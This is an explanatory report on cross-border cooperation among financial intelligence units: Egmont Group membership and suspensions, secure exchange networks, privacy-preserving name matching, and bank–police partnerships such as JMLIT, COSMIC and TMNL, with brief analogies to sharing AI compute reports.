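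To get evidence, the prosecutor normally uses mutual legal assistance, the formal procedure by which one state asks another to gather evidence or carry out a court order. The request goes between central authorities, often justice ministries, or through diplomatic channels. Country B can then use compulsory powers, for instance to make the bank hand over its records in a form that a foreign court will accept. This is slower than an exchange between FIUs because the request has to meet more legal conditions, including rules on admissibility.

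In *Enhancing AML/CFT investigations through informal international co-operation* (2025), a guide for prosecutors, the Egmont Group, the FATF, INTERPOL and UNODC recommend using the informal route before the formal one or alongside it. A prosecutor who is not allowed to approach foreign authorities informally can have the national FIU ask its counterpart. In the furniture case, the prosecutor can use country B's reply to request the records of a specific account at a specific bank for the relevant dates. Without this information, the prosecutor might wait months for the records of an account that turned out to be empty.

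The prosecutor still has to act quickly, because country B's unit can suspend payments only for as long as its national law allows, and the €40,000 could be moved when that period ends. A longer freeze will probably require a court order. If a court in country A then orders the money confiscated, country B will need a formal request before it can enforce the decision.

### The Egmont Secure Web and FIU.net

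The two analysts write to each other over the Egmont Secure Web, a closed electronic system that the group's members own. The first version went into service in 1997. FinCEN's *ESW Privacy Impact Assessment* lists an earlier version among the US agency's systems, so the network relied on one member's technology. In July 2023 the heads of the member units approved a replacement, which the group launched that year and manages itself. Rival states that wanted to exchange compute reports would also have to decide who runs the channel, and would probably find that harder than Egmont's members did.

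Members may use other equally secure networks. The FIUs of Southeast Asia and Australia have built a shared one, and those of the European Union have FIU.net. According to Global Government Fintech's *EU financial crime intelligence sharing platform upgrade goes live* (2025), FIU.net began in 2002 as a project of a few EU units, and a modernised version launched in February 2025. EU law now makes it the only channel for exchanges between the Union's FIUs.

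The European Commission must transfer management of FIU.net to AMLA by 10 July 2027, under the European Union's *Article 73 Transitional management of FIU.net* (2024). In *FIUs EU institutional framework* (2026), Transparency International EU expects AMLA to be fully operational in 2028, when it will begin directly supervising 40 high-risk financial firms.

Although European units share a common channel, AMLA found that they often attach documents in different formats and with varying amounts of detail, so the receiving unit has to write back with questions. In July 2026, AMLA submitted standard templates to the Commission for adoption (AMLA, 2026). The templates' compulsory content would apply soon after publication. From 10 July 2028, units would also have to enter the information directly into fields in FIU.net so that their computers could process it.

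The templates make consent the default too. They preselect a general permission to pass information to any competent authority. A unit that wants to keep the information inside the receiving FIU has to choose that option and, where possible, give its reasons. AMLA accepted that making restriction the default would protect confidential data better, but concluded that units would waste time repeatedly lifting it.

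The EU is also going further than the Egmont Group, whose Principles only encourage units to share information without being asked. A 2024 directive requires a unit that receives a suspicious activity report concerning another member state to promptly forward the report or the relevant information in it. One of the new templates is for sending selected key data before anyone has analysed the report. If countries A and B were both in the EU and the report met the selection criteria, which the Commission has yet to set, country B's FIU would learn about the furniture company almost as soon as the bank in country A reported it. The EU can impose this stricter duty because it can pass laws that bind its members, which the Egmont Group cannot do.

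### Private matching

In the furniture case, a payment record pointed to country B, but often an analyst has a suspect's name and doesn't know which other countries have a file on that person. Asking every FIU would break the rule against unfocused requests. It would also tell well over a hundred foreign authorities that someone who may be innocent is under suspicion. If a training run were split among several countries, an authority might not even have a reason to ask.

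Private matching compares two organizations' records in scrambled form, so that each learns only which entries they have in common. FIU.net has used software called ma3tch to do this. *Enhanced Exchange of Information in Financial Investigations* (Geelhoed and Hoving, 2021) explains how ma3tch works. The paper studies FCInet, a similar network for tax and financial-crime investigators.

The software first puts all names and dates of birth into a standard format, then converts each entry into a code by hashing. The same entry always produces the same code, and nobody can run the calculation backwards to recover the name. The codes are still not safe to share on their own, because someone who knows the method can calculate the codes for millions of likely names and dates and check them against the list. The software therefore merges many people's codes into a single filter, which makes individuals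 much harder to pick out.

Suppose country B wants to use such a filter to let country D check its files for two people, Daniel Weber and Anna Keller. Country B starts with a row of 20 switches, all off. The software converts Weber's name and date of birth into the numbers 3, 8 and 17, and Keller's into 5, 8 and 12. Country B turns on switches 3, 5, 8, 12 and 17 and sends the row to country D. Country D then converts the names and dates of birth in its own files by the same method and checks whether all three of each person's switches are on.

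| Person in country D's files | Numbers | Switches | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Weber | 3, 8, 17 | All on | Correct match |
| Peter Novak | 5, 11, 17 | 11 is off | Correctly no match |
| Maria Silva | 3, 12, 17 | All on by chance | False match |
| Danyel Veber (Weber, misspelt) | 2, 9, 14 | All off | Missed match |

Country D learns that country B probably has a file on Weber, so it can send a well-founded request. It learns nothing about Keller, because she is not in country D's own files. It will also wrongly suspect that country B has a file on Silva until a further inquiry corrects the mistake.

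Real filters are far longer, which makes false matches rarer but doesn't eliminate them. The sender can choose how often they occur. Geelhoed and Hoving give one in 1,000 as an example of a precise setting and one in seven as an imprecise one. If country D checked 50,000 people who were unknown to country B, it would get about 50 false matches with the first setting and more than 7,000 with the second. The imprecise setting can still make sense for sensitive cases, because a match then reveals very little about any one person. No setting can prevent false matches between two people who share a name and date of birth.

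The Egmont Group wants to offer its members something similar on the Secure Web. According to its call for proposals, a unit could check whether another unit holds data on a person before sending a request, without revealing the list of people it is asking about. Each unit would decide whether to take part and which data to include, and would scramble the data on its own computers. The group planned to start building the system in July 2025, and its annual report for 2024–25 describes it as still in development.

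Even a correct match reveals to country D that Weber is of interest to country B, which may be sensitive in itself. With ma3tch, country B does not find out about the match unless country D follows it up, so a dishonest unit could add the names of politicians or business people to its own files to discover whom country B was investigating. Geelhoed and Hoving note that a recipient is free to check people unrelated to the filter's purpose, and that a satisfactory restriction would be hard to devise. They conclude that a filter counts as personal data and that data-protection law applies to it. The main safeguard is the sender's control over who gets the filter. FCInet says its system has no central database and that information leaves a participant only when that participant chooses to share it.

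Misspelt names are a problem because hashing similar entries, such as Weber and Veber, may produce codes that have nothing in common. Putting the data into a standard format before hashing helps with differences in word order, capital letters and accents, and the software can also treat common variants such as Jon and John as the same name. Each of these steps makes it more likely that two different people will match.

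Cryptographers call the general problem private set intersection, and some are working on a "fuzzy" version that tolerates small differences. *Fuzzy Private Set Intersection with large hyperballs* (2024) describes a version in which each entry is a point in space, and the receiver learns which of the other side's points lie within a chosen distance of its own. Some earlier methods revealed details of the sender's exact entries, and others needed general-purpose cryptographic techniques, which tend to be slow. A fuzzy method might recognise Danyel Veber as Daniel Weber, but it could not recognise him under an invented name. Nor could it link two cloud accounts that one developer had opened through unrelated companies, unless the records also contained something the accounts shared, such as their ultimate owner.

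## Who may join the Egmont Group, and what happens when a member cannot be trusted?

Even after private matching, one unit still has to send the other readable information about a suspect. Country B did this in the furniture case because it expected country A's unit to keep the information confidential and use it only for the agreed purpose. The Egmont Group gives its members some reason to expect this of each other by testing units before it admits them and suspending those that later fail to meet its standards.

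### From a meeting in Brussels to a charter

In the early 1990s, staff of the first FIUs got to know each other at FATF events. In June 1995 they held their own meeting at the Egmont-Arenberg Palace in Brussels, which gave the group its name. *出席艾格蒙聯盟第十屆年會出國報告* (葉, 汪 and 詹, 2002), a report by three Taiwanese officials, gives the number of founders as 24 countries and territories, while the Egmont Group's *It all began on June 9, 1995…* gives 13 units. Both can be right, because 24 jurisdictions seem to have sent representatives and 13 of the units there became founding members.

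At first the group had no membership test. According to the *Information Paper on Financial Intelligence Units and the Egmont Group*, participants agreed on a definition in Rome in November 1996, based on the functions of receipt, analysis and dissemination. The following year they applied it to all participating agencies, and 28 met it. Police, judicial and administrative units could all qualify, because the definition described what an agency did, not how a country organised it. The UN convention against organised crime later adopted the same definition, according to FinCEN's *Significant International AMLCFT Events*.

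For years, members shared the group's administrative work. FinCEN did it voluntarily for more than four years, and the Dutch and British units then took turns. In 2007, when it had over 100 members, the group adopted a charter and opened a permanent secretariat in Toronto. Business Recorder reported that Canada promised C$5 million over five years to start the secretariat, after which members would fund it through levies.

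The Egmont Group counted 182 members after its annual meeting in July 2025. The Eurasian Group, a regional counterpart of the FATF, put the figure at 181, but its list of that year's new members leaves out Nauru. Four African units joined in July 2026, bringing the total to 186. These totals seem to include Russia's unit, which the Egmont Group suspended in 2023 but still listed in 2025, so slightly fewer units can use the network.

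### Agencies as members

Under the Egmont Group's Charter, last revised in November 2025, the members are FIUs, not their states. To join, a unit must meet the FATF's definition of an FIU and be willing and legally able to exchange information with all its counterparts. It must also be fully operational, so a country cannot get its unit admitted by passing a law and promising to hire staff later.

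The condition about legal power has caused trouble. 葉 and colleagues report that at the 2002 annual meeting, the chair of the legal working group complained that some units would exchange information only with countries that had signed a legal-assistance treaty or agreement with their own. The chair considered this contrary to the group's principles. The group has well over a hundred members, so requiring a separate treaty for each pair of countries would mean thousands of treaties.

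An applicant needs an existing member to sponsor it. In the procedure of about 2001 that the *Information Paper* describes, the sponsor guided the applicant through a questionnaire and spoke for it in the working group that examined the application. The heads of all the member units then made the final decision. Sponsors also had to confirm that the new unit was operating independently, as Taiwan's unit did for South Korea's in 2002. A working group on membership and compliance now examines applications.

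Because its members are agencies, the group can include places that many governments do not recognise as states, or that belong to another state. Kosovo, Palestine and Taiwan have member units, as do Hong Kong, Jersey and the Cayman Islands. According to an early note on the definition of an FIU, which 葉 and colleagues reprint, the words "central, national agency" imply no political recognition. This is useful because criminals often move money through small offshore financial centres that have their own laws and banks but are not independent countries.

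Every member pays an annual contribution made up of a base amount and an additional amount that rises progressively with national income. The formula weights the size of the economy at 75% and income per person at 25%. India therefore pays mainly because its economy is large, while a small, rich country such as Luxembourg pays more than its size alone would suggest. Contributions have a minimum, and a maximum that prevents any one member's dues from covering most of the budget. Members can also give money voluntarily or lend staff to the secretariat. The secretariat and a committee of members screen gifts from other sources for links to money laundering and for conflicts of interest.

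### Decisions without a veto

The heads of the member units govern the group. They admit, suspend and expel members, choose the chair, approve the budget and amend the Charter, all by consensus. In many international bodies, consensus lets a single member block a decision, which would make it almost impossible to suspend anyone.

The Charter defines consensus as general agreement after members have given due consideration to any formal and substantiated objection. The chair decides whether an objection is substantiated, and can prevent a single member from blocking a decision if the chair thinks the group has dealt with that member's concern. For example, if one unit opposes an applicant because it believes the applicant leaks information, the chair could ask for evidence and have the applicant explain its safeguards. If the explanation seems adequate, the chair can declare the objection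 resolved, even if the unit that raised it still disagrees.

This gives the chair a good deal of influence. The heads can hear appeals against the chair's decisions, but they again decide by consensus, and the same chair presides over their meetings. The Charter also doesn't specify how many objections would stop a proposal. A chair could easily overrule one isolated unit, but overruling thirty would be much harder. The heads elect the chair to two-year terms, and in July 2026 they re-elected Elżbieta Franków-Jaśkiewicz of the Polish unit.

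The group handles most breaches of its rules through its Support and Compliance Process. The principle is "support first", so a unit with a weak law or poor security normally gets advice and training before the heads consider suspending it. This could take too long if, for example, hackers had taken over a member's computers and were reading messages on the Egmont Secure Web. For such cases, the Charter gives the chair an emergency power to cut off a member's access to the Secure Web, after consulting the committee, if there is solid evidence that the member threatens the group's security. The chair must report this to the heads immediately and ask them to confirm it. The unit remains a member in the meantime.

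### Eighteen tests of independence

A unit can have excellent computer security and still be untrustworthy if a minister decides what its analysts investigate. In July 2025, the heads of the Egmont Group's member units turned the principles of independence in its internal guidance into membership requirements. These now form an 18-item appendix to the Charter.

| Subject | What the Charter requires |
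|---|---|
| Decisions | The unit chooses its own priorities, closes its own cases and decides who receives its findings. It can make its own agreements with domestic authorities and foreign units. |
| Separation from a host agency | The unit's core functions are distinct from the host's. The unit controls access to its data, and can keep the host out. |
| Money | The unit has adequate resources, spends them without undue influence from politicians, government or industry, and decides when its staff need to travel. |
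| The head of the unit | The appointment is apolitical, timely and based on merit. Dismissal requires documented poor performance or breach of duty. The head and senior managers defend the unit's independence. |
| Staff | The head defines the jobs and hires the people. Staff do only work that belongs to the unit's mandate, have legal protection when they act in good faith, and meet standards of integrity. |
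| Accountability | The unit answers for its actions, and its funding and governance are transparent. Evaluators look at how the rules work in practice as well as on paper. |

Some of these requirements will be expensive. A unit inside a police force or ministry now needs its own servers, its own document management system, and premises that only its staff and management can enter. Other requirements are hard to measure. For instance, the Charter allows a minister to appoint the head of a unit, provided that the head is not beholden to the minister afterwards. An outsider would find it harder to tell whether the head takes instructions from the minister than to check whether the analysts' offices are locked off from the rest of the building.

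Existing members have until 30 November 2028 to comply. Before then, the Egmont Group will not review or punish them over the new provisions if they can show they are trying to comply, and its committee can grant extensions. In November 2026 the group published guidance on how to meet the requirements. Some units with serious gaps in their independence will probably remain in good standing for at least two more years, and their counterparts will have to judge how far to trust them.

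### Requests with a political motive

Independence also protects people in other countries, because a government that controls its FIU can use it to spy on opponents abroad. The *Information Paper* already recognised that authorities might misuse information about innocent people and businesses.

Suppose country E's government wants to know who finances an exiled journalist living in country B. It tells its FIU to write to country B's FIU, alleging that the journalist has laundered embezzled public money and asking for the journalist's bank records for the past year, including the names of everyone who paid into the account. The request includes a reason and a purpose, as the rules on exchange require, and may look no different from country A's request about the furniture company.

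Country B's analyst can ask for more detail, and might notice that the supposed embezzler is a well-known critic of the government. But the evidence for the embezzlement, if there is any, is in country E. If country B sends the records, it can forbid country E's unit to pass them to the security service, but is unlikely to find out if the unit disobeys.

Much therefore depends on whether the head of country E's unit can refuse to send the request. The rules on appointment, dismissal and hiring make refusal safer, because the minister cannot lawfully dismiss the head for it or replace the analysts with more obedient ones. These rules offer little protection in a country where the courts also obey the government. In that case, other members can decline individual requests from the unit, or the group can suspend it.

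### Nigeria and El Salvador

The Egmont Group suspended Nigeria's unit in July 2017. The unit was then part of the Economic and Financial Crimes Commission, the country's main anti-corruption police, and other members doubted its independence and its ability to keep their information confidential. Nigeria passed a law in 2018 that separated the unit from the commission, and the group lifted the suspension that September. Also in 2018, the group suspended El Salvador's unit, which belonged to the attorney general's office, again over a lack of autonomy.

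Both units have since regained the group's trust. In 2025, according to the Egmont Group's annual report, representatives of the Nigerian and Salvadoran units joined the board that governs the Secure Web, the channel members use to share confidential information. A Nigerian official was also one of the group's two vice-chairs.

Nigeria's suspension probably put useful pressure on the country's legislature. A country outside the network finds it harder to trace stolen money abroad, and Nigeria had a great deal to trace. Lawmakers could also correct the fault by passing a single act, so both sides knew what would end the suspension.

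### Russia

Russia's unit, Rosfinmonitoring, joined the Egmont Group in 2002, and Russia hosted the group's annual meeting in St Petersburg in 2012. *參加2012年「第20屆艾格蒙聯盟年會」出國報告* (張 and 吳, 2012) reports that delegates from 109 countries attended. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, other members had to decide whether to keep sharing intelligence with Rosfinmonitoring.

The heads of the member units acted against Rosfinmonitoring in two steps. On 13 December 2022, they agreed on restrictions at an online meeting. The State Financial Monitoring Service of Ukraine's *The Egmont Group of Financial Intelligence Units applies countermeasures against rosfinmonitoring* describes long debates that ended in consensus. According to the US Treasury's *Statement from Under Secretary for Terrorism and Financial Intelligence Brian Nelson* (2023), Rosfinmonitoring lost its leadership,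 advisory and representative positions, and could no longer host meetings or attend them in person. It apparently kept its access to the Secure Web.

The FATF went further in February 2023 and suspended Russia's membership. It called the war a gross violation of Russia's commitment to international cooperation, The Express Tribune (2023) reported. The Egmont Group followed on 18 October, when the heads of its member units suspended Rosfinmonitoring after a three-hour online discussion. The suspension barred Rosfinmonitoring from the Secure Web, according to Comsure's *Egmont Group Suspends Russia Over War in Ukraine* (2023).

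In its public statement, the Egmont Group (2023) expressed concern about the war's effects on Ukraine's FIU. It said that Rosfinmonitoring's position on its government's actions, and the way the unit had chosen to communicate, had severely eroded trust. The suspension would last as long as the group needed it to protect its interests. The statement included no accusation that Rosfinmonitoring had leaked information or sent improper requests.

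TASS reported that Rosfinmonitoring called the decision "all politics" and said it had no legal basis and violated the group's charter. Rosfinmonitoring also complained that the group had ignored well-argued objections from many other units' representatives. Russia's ambassador in Washington argued that the United States would suffer too, because Rosfinmonitoring would have to pause some of its international work (Russian Embassy in the US's *Ambassador Anatoly Antonov’s answer to a media question* (2023)).

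The Russian objection has some force. The group calls itself apolitical, and its current Charter allows it to suspend members that fail to meet the Charter or the Principles. The October 2023 statement cites no provision that Rosfinmonitoring had broken, and the US Treasury gave the invasion as the reason. If a government's conduct is enough to exclude its FIU, then admitting agencies rather than states protects those agencies less than it seems to.

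But the group blamed Rosfinmonitoring's own position and conduct as well as the government's war. The Charter describes mutual trust as the foundation of cooperation, and it is hard to see how Ukraine's unit could have kept sending the names of suspects to Moscow. A suspension on these grounds is much harder to end than Nigeria's was, because no reform the unit could make would stop the war.

The ambassador was also right that the suspension harms other countries. If a fraudster in Europe sends stolen money to a Russian bank, investigators can no longer use the Secure Web to ask where it went. Criminals who know this have a reason to send money there. Excluding an untrustworthy member protects the other members' information but makes some money harder for them to trace.

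### Taiwan's membership and China's absence

The largest gap in the Egmont Group's membership is mainland China. Its unit is not on the group's 2025 member list, although the units of Hong Kong and Macao are, and the four units that joined in July 2026 were all from Africa. If China were also absent from a network for compute reports, the network would lack one of the two countries that together have most of the world's leading AI hardware.

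China has long been under some pressure to join the Egmont Group. According to FinCEN, the finance ministers of the G20, which includes China, promised in November 2001 to set up or maintain FIUs and to promote universal participation in the group. China has also been a member of the FATF since 2007, and under FATF standards a country's FIU should apply for Egmont membership.

In 2002 China was not in the Egmont Group because it had no FIU. 葉 and colleagues noted that Beijing planned to create one under its central bank the following year. They expected that the group would then be much more likely to invite China, and worried that Taiwan's position would become difficult.

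China did set up a unit. In February 2019 the FATF concluded that China had the foundation for a sound system against money laundering but should strengthen its FIU and make better use of financial intelligence, according to Caixin Global's *China Needs to Do Better Collecting Data on Money Laundering, Agency Says* (2019). This criticism of the unit's work does not show that the Egmont Group rejected an application from China, or that China applied.

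Taiwan's unit joined in 1998 under the name "Taiwan" and is still a member under that name. Taiwan has few seats in international organisations, and its officials have worked hard to be useful to the group. 張 and 吳 report that by 2012 Taiwan was helping the units of Vietnam, Cambodia, Brunei and Nepal prepare for membership. All but Vietnam's had joined by 2025. Taiwan has also lent the secretariat a senior officer since 2015 and given money for training. In 2026 its unit won the group's annual prize for the best case, for investigating a laundering network linked to scams.

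Taiwan's membership could be an obstacle if Beijing wanted to join. The Charter requires members to be willing to exchange information with all their counterparts, so the mainland's unit would have to accept requests from an agency listed under the name "Taiwan". The Chinese government regards Taiwan as part of China and might object. Other obstacles could include the weaknesses that the FATF found and the new requirements on independence. A unit under a central bank that answers to the Communist Party might struggle to show that politicians do not influence whom it investigates.

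## What do joint taskforces of police and banks add to one-way reporting?

The Egmont Group's rules protect information once it reaches an FIU, but they do little for the bank that supplied it. The bank seldom hears whether its report was useful, and it can see only its own accounts. In the furniture case, two banks each reported a company with the same director, and neither learned of the other's report. If the organisers had opened a third account at a bank that noticed nothing odd, country A's analyst might have missed it.

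Many countries have tried to close these gaps with public-private partnerships, which are standing arrangements for authorities and firms to share and work on intelligence beyond the reports firms must file. FATF's *Information Sharing to Combat Illicit Finance* (2026) counts at least 84 of them, although international standards do not require any. Most share general information, such as the warning signs of a new kind of fraud. Somewhat fewer, between 55% and 65% of the jurisdictions surveyed, also share information about particular cases, which raises harder legal questions. About 64% give firms feedback on their reports. Firms have less reason to put effort into sharing when feedback is sparse or late.

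### The Joint Money Laundering Intelligence Taskforce

The UK's Joint Money Laundering Intelligence Taskforce (JMLIT) started as a pilot in 2015. According to the National Crime Agency's *10 Year Anniversary of the UK's Public Private Partnerships*, the agency developed it with the Home Office, the City of London Police, the banking association UK Finance and a few financial institutions. No comparable country had anything like it at the time. JMLIT has grown from 12 member organisations to more than 200, including foreign banks, payment processors, telecoms companies and cryptocurrency firms, which work alongside police and regulators. The National Economic Crime Centre, part of the National Crime Agency, leads it.

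The legal protection for suspicious activity reports does not clearly cover a bank's conversations with detectives, so JMLIT relies on section 7 of the Crime and Courts Act 2013. Section 7 allows anyone to disclose information to the National Crime Agency, without breaching a duty of confidence, to help the agency carry out its functions. The agency may disclose what it holds for certain purposes, such as preventing or detecting crime. Data-protection law still applies, and banks can decline to answer.

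The agency can lawfully pass a member's information to any party it thinks appropriate, if it does so for one of these purposes. FATF reports that in practice the agency always asks the firm that supplied the information for consent, much as one FIU must ask another. Members must pass security vetting because investigators tell them about live cases. They may share what they learn with colleagues in their own banking group, even abroad, but not with anyone outside the private members. The taskforce also has a procedure for removing a member.

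Suppose country A had a similar taskforce when its fraud police were investigating the furniture company. The police would give vetted staff from six banks the director's name, both companies' names and the foreign login addresses, and explain what they suspected. Each bank would then search its own records. Four might find nothing, but the fifth might find an account for a third company, opened with the same passport, and the sixth a personal account that received money from all three companies. Both accounts would be new leads for the police, because each had looked ordinary on its own and neither bank had filed a report.

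FinCEN's scheme for sending names to banks reaches far more institutions than a JMLIT query does. But JMLIT's investigators can discuss a case with bank staff, who then know what to look for besides a name.

The National Crime Agency describes one such inquiry from 2023 into the criminals behind Reveton, a program that locked victims' computers until they paid. Its developers offered it as a service to less skilled criminals. The investigators worked with the FBI and the US Secret Service, and JMLIT's operations group helped by finding 11 new subjects and a new bank account. These findings helped identify several suspects, including a Belarusian man who was arrested in Spain and extradited to the United States.

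Most British firms with a duty to report do not belong to JMLIT, so the National Economic Crime Centre also sends the wider industry alerts that describe a criminal method and how to recognise it. It issued 13 in the year to March 2026, according to its *NECC Annual Report 2025-2026*. One warned that criminals were adding stolen card details to the payment apps on their own phones, which can bypass a bank's usual fraud controls. An official on loan from the telecoms regulator led the work on that alert, because the fraud depended on technology that bankers might not understand well.

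Since 2024, British banks and investigators have also been looking for suspects whom nobody has named yet. In the Data Fusion project, eight large banks combine account and transaction data with information from law enforcement, and a team of police officers, bank investigators and data scientists analyses it. The pilot became permanent in July 2025, and the team has since sent more than 100 pieces of intelligence to law enforcement and more than 50 to banks. Unlike an ordinary JMLIT query, which begins with a suspect, the team's analysis can begin with a pattern in the data, which requires examining the accounts of many more people.

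### The taskforce's published results

The National Economic Crime Centre reports these outcomes for JMLIT in 2025–26:

| Outcome | Total |
|---|---|
| Arrests | 105 |
| New accounts associated with criminality | 1,638 |
| New suspects | 326 |
| Money "identified, restrained, seized, filed for civil recovery" | £47.2 million |

The centre runs the taskforce, so it is reporting on its own work. It counts outcomes that JMLIT "directly or indirectly generated", and does not estimate how many of the 105 arrests the police would have made anyway by writing to each bank separately. It also does not say how many arrests led to convictions, or how many queries the banks had to answer. The £47.2 million includes money that was identified but not frozen, so the amount that a court froze could be much smaller.

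The figures are also a poor guide to whether JMLIT is improving, because they cover different kinds of arrest. The National Crime Agency counted just over 419 arrests in the taskforce's first ten years, or about 42 a year, that resulted directly from the partnership's intelligence. The new figure of 105 is much higher, but it includes indirect arrests too.

Other countries have similar trouble measuring results. In the same FATF study, Austria says the results of its partnership "almost doubled" within six months of setting up a group on shell companies. The number of freezing orders rose from 117 in the whole of 2025 to 181 by June 2026, but the value of confiscation orders fell from €186 million to €18.2 million, though one of those sums may be a misprint. FATF acknowledges that partnerships still struggle to set performance indicators, and that there is limited data on whether they improve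 the quality of suspicious activity reports.

The case for JMLIT therefore rests more on individual investigations like the Reveton one than on its totals. Such investigations show that banks can supply leads the police did not have, but not how often they do so or at what cost.

### Fintel Alliance

Australia's FIU, AUSTRAC, leads the Fintel Alliance, a partnership in which bank staff work in the same offices as AUSTRAC analysts and the police. Members communicate daily. They have different levels of security clearance, so a firm can take part in some of the work without seeing the most sensitive material.

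One of its projects concerned "cuckoo smurfing", which launders cash through the accounts of people who may be innocent. Suppose a family in Sydney expects A$9,000 from a relative overseas. The relative pays a money-transfer agent who works for a criminal group. The agent keeps that money abroad for the group, and an accomplice in Sydney deposits A$9,000 of drug cash in the family's account. The family has no reason to complain because it receives the right amount, and the group has moved its profits overseas without sending money across a border.

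A single bank sees only some of the cash deposits, and each may be too small to trigger a threshold report, so the alliance's members combined their data and expertise to study the method. According to FATF, the early work helped police secure convictions and seize millions of dollars, along with guns and drugs. Banks also withdrew some high-risk cash deposit services. This made the method harder to use, a benefit that arrest totals don't measure.

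The project led the alliance to set up an analytics hub, where staff from AUSTRAC, the police and industry later examined tens of millions of data points. They identified new suspects and about A$4 million in suspected cuckoo smurfing. That is a modest sum for so much data, though the transactions may lead investigators to larger networks.

### Warnings between banks and Singapore's COSMIC

JMLIT and the Fintel Alliance depend on an authority to bring the banks together. Banks might act faster if they could warn each other directly, and the UK has twice passed laws to let them. FATF found that banks used the first law, from 2017, only six times in 2020 and 2021 and not at all since, even though it protected banks that shared in good faith. A 2023 law made direct sharing easier, and banks do use it. In one case, a bank warned another that a customer was depositing large amounts of cash and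 quickly moving the money to an account there. The second bank traced a network through which more than £10 million had passed, reported it, and restricted over £1 million. It then warned seven other institutions. The police have so far frozen £159,000 of the money.

In April 2024, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, launched COSMIC, a platform it developed with six large commercial banks. The banks use it to share information about customers who show signs of possible financial crime. COSMIC covers three risks: the misuse of companies and other legal entities, money laundering through trade, and the financing of weapons of mass destruction.

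A Singaporean case that began before COSMIC existed shows the danger in trade finance when each lender sees only the papers for its own loans. In 2019 a bank told the police that a company seemed to be inventing shipments and understating its invoices. The police shared information with other banks through an existing partnership, and those banks filed reports of their own. The company's former chief financial officer had deceived 16 institutions out of more than $469 million and was sentenced to 20 years in prison. Lenders might have stopped lending sooner if they had been able to share information with each other.

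COSMIC has its own legal basis in Singapore's Financial Services and Markets Act, which protects banks that share information on the platform. MAS can see everything they share, so it can check that banks are not using the system for other purposes, such as finding out about a competitor's clients, and better supervise how they deal with financial crime. This access also gives the state information it might not otherwise receive. In the UK, by contrast, a bank can warn another without telling the authorities, unless it has something it must report.

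### The Dutch plan to pool transactions

Five Dutch banks, ABN AMRO, ING, Rabobank, Triodos Bank and de Volksbank, founded Transaction Monitoring Netherlands (TMNL) in 2020 to examine their customers' payments together, even before anyone had become a suspect. They reasoned that criminals launder an estimated €16 billion a year in the Netherlands, often through networks of accounts at several banks, and that each bank sees only part of a network (AML Intelligence, 2023).

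The Dutch banking association says that payments that look normal to each bank separately may indicate money laundering when combined. Privacy-Web's *AP waarschuwt voor bancair sleepnet* quotes the association's chairman as saying that joint monitoring is the only way to find such patterns. COSMIC and JMLIT queries could miss them, because a bank uses COSMIC only when it already has some concern about a customer, and a JMLIT query needs a suspect to start from.

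In October 2022 the Dutch government sent parliament a bill that would have given banks a legal basis for jointly monitoring nearly all their customers' transactions. The data-protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, called this mass surveillance by a "banking dragnet" and argued that the bill exceeded the limits set by European court rulings on privacy. Parliament then postponed work on the bill because it was politically controversial.

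Meanwhile the EU was negotiating a regulation that would apply directly in every member state. A draft agreed by national governments would have let each country decide how much data its banks could share, but this option was dropped. Van der Lee and Van Weyenberg's *Vragen van het lid Van der Lee (GroenLinks-PvdA)* (2024), a written exchange between a Dutch member of parliament and the finance minister, explains that the European Parliament wanted the same rules everywhere and rejected the option. The European Commission feared that financial firms would move to whichever country allowed the most sharing. Among the national governments, only the Dutch expressly insisted on keeping the option.

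The resulting provision, Article 75 of the Anti-Money Laundering Regulation, allows joint monitoring on different terms. The finance ministry set out the differences for parliament in *Verschillen en overeenkomsten bepaling over gezamenlijke transactiemonitoring uit het AML-pakket*.

| | Dutch bill | Article 75 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may take part | Banks in the Netherlands | Reporting entities of any kind across the EU, and public bodies |
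| Whose transactions they may share | Those of all customers, except private individuals' payments under €100 | Those of customers with a higher risk, or whose risk a firm needs more information to judge |
| What else they may share | Nothing | Customer details, ultimate owners and, if the FIU agrees, suspicious transactions |
| Who checks the scheme before it starts | Nobody | Supervisors, if necessary with the data-protection authority |

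The EU rule is broader than the Dutch bill in every respect except that it lets a scheme include only customers who already seem risky. TMNL depended on searching everyone's payments for patterns that no single bank would find suspicious, which such a scheme cannot do. The minister confirmed in April 2024 that TMNL could continue if it met the new conditions. In July the banks decided that its existing model did not meet them, according to *Shock as Dutch banks' AML coalition, TMNL winds down operations* (O'Donoghue, 2024). They wound TMNL down and planned to explore a model that would comply.

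More targeted cooperation has survived in the Netherlands. Since 2017, four public authorities and several banks have shared the names of terrorism suspects in a joint taskforce, under conditions set by the Dutch law on police data. The government made the taskforce permanent in 2019. Its members exchange information about people the authorities already suspect, so the taskforce does not need to monitor the general public.

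### How Article 75 will work

Article 75 will apply from 10 July 2027. The European Union (2024) defines a partnership under it as a mechanism for reporting entities, and where applicable public authorities, to share and process information. Firms must notify their supervisors before starting one. The supervisors then verify that the partnership can comply with the article and that its members have assessed the effects on people's privacy.

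The partnership must log what its members share and must disguise customers' identities, for example by replacing names with codes. Members may not let an algorithm make decisions without human involvement. Before acting on information from another member, a bank must make its own assessment and cannot rely on that information alone. With some exceptions, it may not pass the information to anyone outside the partnership.

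Suppose country A is in the EU. The furniture company's bank could probably share the company's details, since the company is new and sends money abroad almost as fast as it arrives. A second bank could then recognise the director. But the student may also have a personal account at a third bank, showing only wages, rent and a single €300 payment from a stranger. That bank would have no grounds to treat the student as a higher risk, so it could not share the account's details, even though the €300 payment might help identify the organisers.

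The partnership could cover a large share of all customers if firms may readily include those whose risk they are still trying to judge. Under a narrower reading of the rules, it would cover only people whom banks have already reported. The EDPB, the EU's data-protection board, is preparing joint guidelines with AMLA on how firms can share information while protecting personal data.

The people behind safeAML, a German system, already hope it will qualify. Three banks connected to it have exchanged current information since April 2025 through EuroDaT, a trustee owned by the state of Hesse. A bank investigating a payment can ask the bank at the other end about it, which used to require slow manual correspondence. No one outside the participating banks, including the trustee, can read the transaction data.

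### An offer to link national partnerships

Like the reporting duty, most partnerships are confined to one country, with some exceptions. JMLIT has sent selected queries to the Fintel Alliance and answered some from the United States. Europol, the EU's police agency, hosts a partnership of 98 institutions from more than 30 countries, including 28 FIUs and 30 financial institutions. But FATF finds that cooperation on specific cases remains uneven. Countries mostly exchange trends and warning signs.

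The Egmont Group's members adopted a statement on public-private partnerships (PPPs) at their annual meeting in Baku on 9 July 2026. The Egmont Group (2026) offered to act "where possible" as "an enabler among national PPPs" by helping FIUs exchange what these partnerships learn. It prefers separate partnerships on specific shared risks to one worldwide model. The members listed fraud, corruption and environmental crime among the priorities. They also agreed that people should keep the final say over any analysis by AI, and that a partnership can be useful without expensive technology.

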